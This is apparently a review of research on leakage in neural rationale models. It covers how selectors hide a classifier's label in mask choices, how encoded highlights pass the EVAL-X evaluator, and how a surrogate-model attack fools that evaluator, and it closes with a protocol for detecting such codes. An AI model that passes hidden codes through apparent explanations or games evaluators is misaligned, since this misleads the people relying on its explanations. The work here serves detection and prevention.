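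If masks keep each token with probability one half, a 774-token review will almost always have between 340 and 430 tokens left, whereas a human highlight has about 73. The evaluator would almost never train on anything so short, so a low score for a highlight might only reflect unfamiliar input. Drawing a different masking rate for each text would help. The theory in *Don't be fooled*, by Jethani and colleagues, allows this because it requires only that every subset of features has some chance of appearing and that the masks are drawn independently of the data.

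### Encoded highlights that pass

Hsia and colleagues built highlights that encode a classifier's prediction and still do well on EVAL-X. They counted how often each token occurred in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new film review, a full-text classifier with 92.5 per cent accuracy predicts the label, and the method selects the k tokens most typical of that label compared with the other. A fixed code book recovers the prediction from the selected tokens every time.

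| Tokens selected | Evaluator's accuracy (five seeds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 ± 6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6 ± 6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7 ± 5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4 ± 2.6 |
| 100 | 92.4 ± 0.2 |

Jethani and colleagues said that encoding should cause a sharp decline in accuracy, but gave no figure. Hsia and colleagues set the limit at 10 per cent, so their highlights of ten or more tokens pass. The result for ten tokens is close to the limit, and the variation between seeds suggests that these highlights would have failed with some evaluators. At 100 tokens, accuracy hardly declines.

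Hsia and colleagues also attacked the evaluator directly. Anyone with its weights can search a review for a single token that makes it output the desired label. To attack it without the weights, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and used the imitations' majority vote. The real evaluator then scored 83.0 per cent with 50 tokens and 91.0 per cent with 100.

I think the first attack shows more about what EVAL-X measures. Words typical of negative reviews are evidence for a negative label, and the evaluator correctly treats them as such. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words support the label, but not whether the selector chose them because it had already predicted that label. The attack is a dominant selector that picks persuasive words, much like the second construction by Zheng and colleagues.

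This case counts as leakage under Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, because Hsia and colleagues' selector uses a prediction from the full text, and the definition allows a selection to depend only on the selected features. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues prove that an explanation built around the predicted class can mislead readers by making that class look likelier than the full input does. For example, if a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52 per cent, a highlight built for that prediction could leave out the notes that suggest the patient will survive.

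The definition also suggests a test that doesn't depend on a drop in accuracy. Without leakage, an ideal evaluator would be calibrated on the selector's highlights. If it gave a set of highlights a 0.6 probability of being negative, about 60 per cent of them would come from negative reviews. In the invented counts from the review about Iran, the evaluator would give "disappointed" a 0.6 probability of being negative, but 90 per cent of the reviews from which the selector passes on that word are negative. Comparing accuracy would also reveal the leakage here, because the evaluator would get 600 of the 1,000 reviews right and the model 800.

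Suppose that 95 per cent of reviews containing "dreadful" are negative, 95 per cent of those containing "delightful" are positive, and a small group contains both. In that group, the selector selects "dreadful" if the review mentions Iran and "delightful" if it doesn't, and this rule gives the right label 80 per cent of the time. The evaluator would predict the same label as the model for every review, so its accuracy wouldn't fall. But it would assign 95 per cent probability to labels that are right only 80 per cent of the time.

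### Training methods that prevent a code

REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced together with EVAL-X, applies the same idea during training. The predictor learns from random masks, exactly as the evaluator does. The selector learns to maximise

log q(y | h ⊙ x) − λ‖h‖,

where q is that predictor and ‖h‖ is the number of selected features. The selector's masks never train the predictor, so the two networks can't develop a code together. On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected feature 11 every time. It also picked more irrelevant features than BASE-X did (10.7 per cent of its selections on the first dataset, against 1.3). Two radiologists ranked its highlights best for 50 chest X-rays, with an average rank of 1.08 out of four, though their ranking measures plausibility.

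REAL-X's own predictor scored 7.1 points higher than the evaluator on the digits, even though both networks had trained on random masks. One explanation is that the selector picked pixels that happened to influence its own predictor, as in Hsia and colleagues' attack on the evaluator.

Oosterhuis and colleagues found stronger evidence that REAL-X can leak. They generated every possible combination of ten binary features and computed the lowest error that a selector could reach without leakage for a given number of selected features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had lower errors than this, so all four must have leaked.

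Their earlier example, in which the label is the sum of two independent features, helps show how this can happen with a predictor that has not learned a code. Suppose the predictor outputs the average label given the features it receives, which is 1.5 for a single 1, 0.5 for a single 0 and 1 for no features.

| Features | Label | What the selector passes on | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
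| 1, 1 | 2 | one 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | one 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average error is 0.125, and the selector passes on an average of half a feature per example. If it passed on one feature for a random half of the examples, the error would be 0.375. The selector's error is lower because it reads both features and then chooses the input that brings the predictor closest to the label. Training the predictor on random masks prevents a private code but not a dominant selector.

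Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which prevents both. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector either stops or reveals another feature, based only on the features it has already revealed. It can never hide a feature again. Everything that influenced the selection therefore appears in the explanation, so they can prove that SUWR has no leakage. In the ten-feature test, its error stayed close to the computed limit without falling below it. On a synthetic benchmark like the one described above, it always selected feature 11. Its drawback is that it has to choose the first feature without seeing any. They tested it on tabular data and small images, but not on text.

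*Hide&Seek* keeps joint training but conceals the mask from the predictor. Each feature that the predictor receives is a mixture,

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j,

where m_j is a mask value between 0 and 1 and x̂_j is a random draw from the values that feature takes in the data. Unselected features then look like ordinary values instead of blanks. Across 20 runs on each of three synthetic datasets, the method identified feature 11 as important in a median of 100 per cent of cases, against about 51 per cent for INVASE and 58 for L2X.

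The guarantee against leakage in *Hide&Seek* assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1 and that the replacements are drawn to fit the selected features. The tested version meets neither condition. For example, a feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, yet 40 per cent of its value reaches the predictor. *Hide&Seek* also lists REAL-X as free of leakage, which contradicts Oosterhuis and colleagues, but the two papers seem to define leakage differently. *Hide&Seek* addresses predictors that exploit the pattern of replaced values, and REAL-X does prevent that. Under Oosterhuis and colleagues' stricter definition, even the version of *Hide&Seek* covered by the guarantee could leak, because its selector reads the whole input before choosing features.

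Random replacements would also be easier to spot in text. If a predictor received "extraordinarily horrendous" surrounded by randomly drawn words, it could learn that the one coherent phrase was the highlight. A language model could fill the gaps with words that fit, but it might add evidence that wasn't in the review.

### A measured case in text

Holvoet's (2025) master's thesis from Delft, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, provides direct evidence of encoding in text models. Holvoet used FEVER, a dataset in which judging whether a document supports a claim requires knowing the claim. A classifier trained on the documents alone was only 56 per cent accurate. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for every claim token they selected. The best model selected none of the claim and still reached 80 per cent accuracy with highlights covering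 10 per cent of the input.

The penalty forced the models to leave the claim out, but some models left out nearly all of it without the penalty. Models trained in the ordinary way selected between 2 and 94 per cent of the claim, depending on the random seed. Some of those that selected only 2 to 4 per cent had a test accuracy of 75 to 77 per cent.

Holvoet inspected the highlights and found no pattern that explained how they carried the label, but one highlight suggests how they might have. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", a model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document, along with two separator tokens. When a selector picks document words that echo the claim, the predictor can infer something about the claim even if the claim itself isn't selected. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the choice reveals the values of unselected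 features.

Holvoet defines the degree of unfaithfulness as

u = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of an independent predictor,

with both predictors receiving the same highlights. For the best models that avoided the claim, u was 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 on the validation set. The independent predictor is a BERT classifier trained on full texts, so part of the gap may come from its unfamiliarity with fragments. An evaluator trained on random masks would be a better choice.

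To reduce u, Holvoet adds a matching loss, the average squared difference between the two predictors' outputs before conversion to probabilities. The independent predictor stays fixed, so a code it can't use increases the loss. The table gives averages over all runs, with highlights limited to 10 or 20 per cent of the text. Overlap is the number of tokens shared by the model's highlight and the human one, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

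| Highlight length | Unfaithfulness, without → with matching loss | Overlap with human highlights, without → with matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.26 |

The improvement in u is less impressive than it looks because training rewarded agreement with the kind of predictor that u uses as its standard. The gain in overlap also doesn't hold for the models with the best validation accuracy, whose overlap fell from 0.27 to 0.23 at the shorter length and from 0.28 to 0.23 at the longer one. The matching loss seems to help bad runs more than good ones.

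### Applying the tests to supervised selectors

None of these studies trained its selectors on human highlights. The same tests work on selectors that were trained this way, because they need only a trained model, its masks and some labelled texts, but the results mean something different. A supervised selector learns to pick words that support a label, so a good EVAL-X score is to be expected even if the selector is dominant. A mask-only probe may find label information that came from the annotators, especially in e-SNLI.

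| What the selector does | Mask-only probe | Evaluator trained on random masks | Edits to unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| encodes the label in uninformative words | above baseline, if the probe can learn the code | accuracy falls sharply | can change the label |
| hides a code in a human-like highlight | above baseline, if the probe can learn the code | accuracy may hardly fall | can change the label |
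| is dominant and picks weak evidence | may stay near baseline | accuracy falls | can change the label |
| is dominant and picks persuasive evidence | may stay near baseline | accuracy may not fall, but confidence is too high | can change the label |

The second and fourth rows matter most for models trained on human highlights, and in both the evaluator's accuracy is a weak guide.

A developer can prevent a mask code without reducing overlap with human highlights. In a pipeline, they could keep the supervised selector and replace only the predictor with one trained on random masks. Token F1 would stay the same because the selector would not change. The new predictor could not learn that an unmarked premise means "neutral" in e-SNLI, since random masks blank out premises just as often for the other two labels. Accuracy would probably fall, and the size of the drop would indicate how much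 the old predictor had relied on the code.

For joint training, the developer could add the highlight loss to REAL-X's selector objective. Selecting an eleventh token only to signal the label would then not improve the objective, because the predictor never learns what the token signals. Training would still push the selector away from the human marks whenever other words influenced the predictor more, so overlap might fall somewhat.

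Preventing a dominant selector is likely to reduce plausibility much more than testing for one. SUWR must include every word it has read in the highlight, and annotators marked only 9.4 per cent of the average film review. A selector that had to read the whole review to find those words would therefore highlight all of it and get a token F1 of about 0.17. It could do better by stopping early or by reading on from a promising phrase, but I doubt it would come close to a supervised selector. *Don't be fooled* recommends a milder remedy, preferring highlights that keep the probability of each label close to its value for the full text. For a review that mixes praise and criticism, such a highlight would often need to include both, whereas annotators tend to mark only the side that supports the label.

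### A short protocol

The following checks use held-out texts and should cover several random seeds, since Holvoet's models varied so much between runs.

1. **Mask-only probe.** Train a classifier to predict the model's decisions from its masks alone. Compare it with a classifier that receives only the length of the text, and with the same probe applied to a pipeline selector trained on the same human marks. A higher score than the pipeline's suggests that joint training added a code. To find out whether the predictor uses it, keep the mask and replace the selected words with neutral filler. If the predictor still tends to return its original labels, it is reading the mask.

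2. **Evaluator trained on random masks.** Vary the masking rate so that training includes highlights of the length the selector produces. Report the difference in accuracy between the model's predictor and the evaluator, with its spread over seeds, instead of applying a pass mark. Then check the evaluator's calibration on the selector's highlights and on random masks of the same length. Neural networks are often overconfident, so only the excess over the random masks counts as evidence of leakage.

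3. **Edits to unselected words.** Change a word that the selector left out, such as "Iran" to "Hawaii", and run the whole model again. If the mask and the selected words stay the same but the label changes, information is bypassing the mask and the implementation is faulty. If the label changes and the new highlight includes the edited word, the selector may simply have found new evidence. The clearest sign of a dominant selector is a changed label when neither version of the edited word was ever selected.

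Only the third check directly tests whether an unselected word affects the decision, but it depends on trying the right words. Names of people, places and products are a reasonable start, because annotators seldom mark them and replacing them rarely changes the correct label. If replacing them often changes the prediction, a developer could switch to predict-select-verify, which at least makes clear that the label was predicted before the words were selected.
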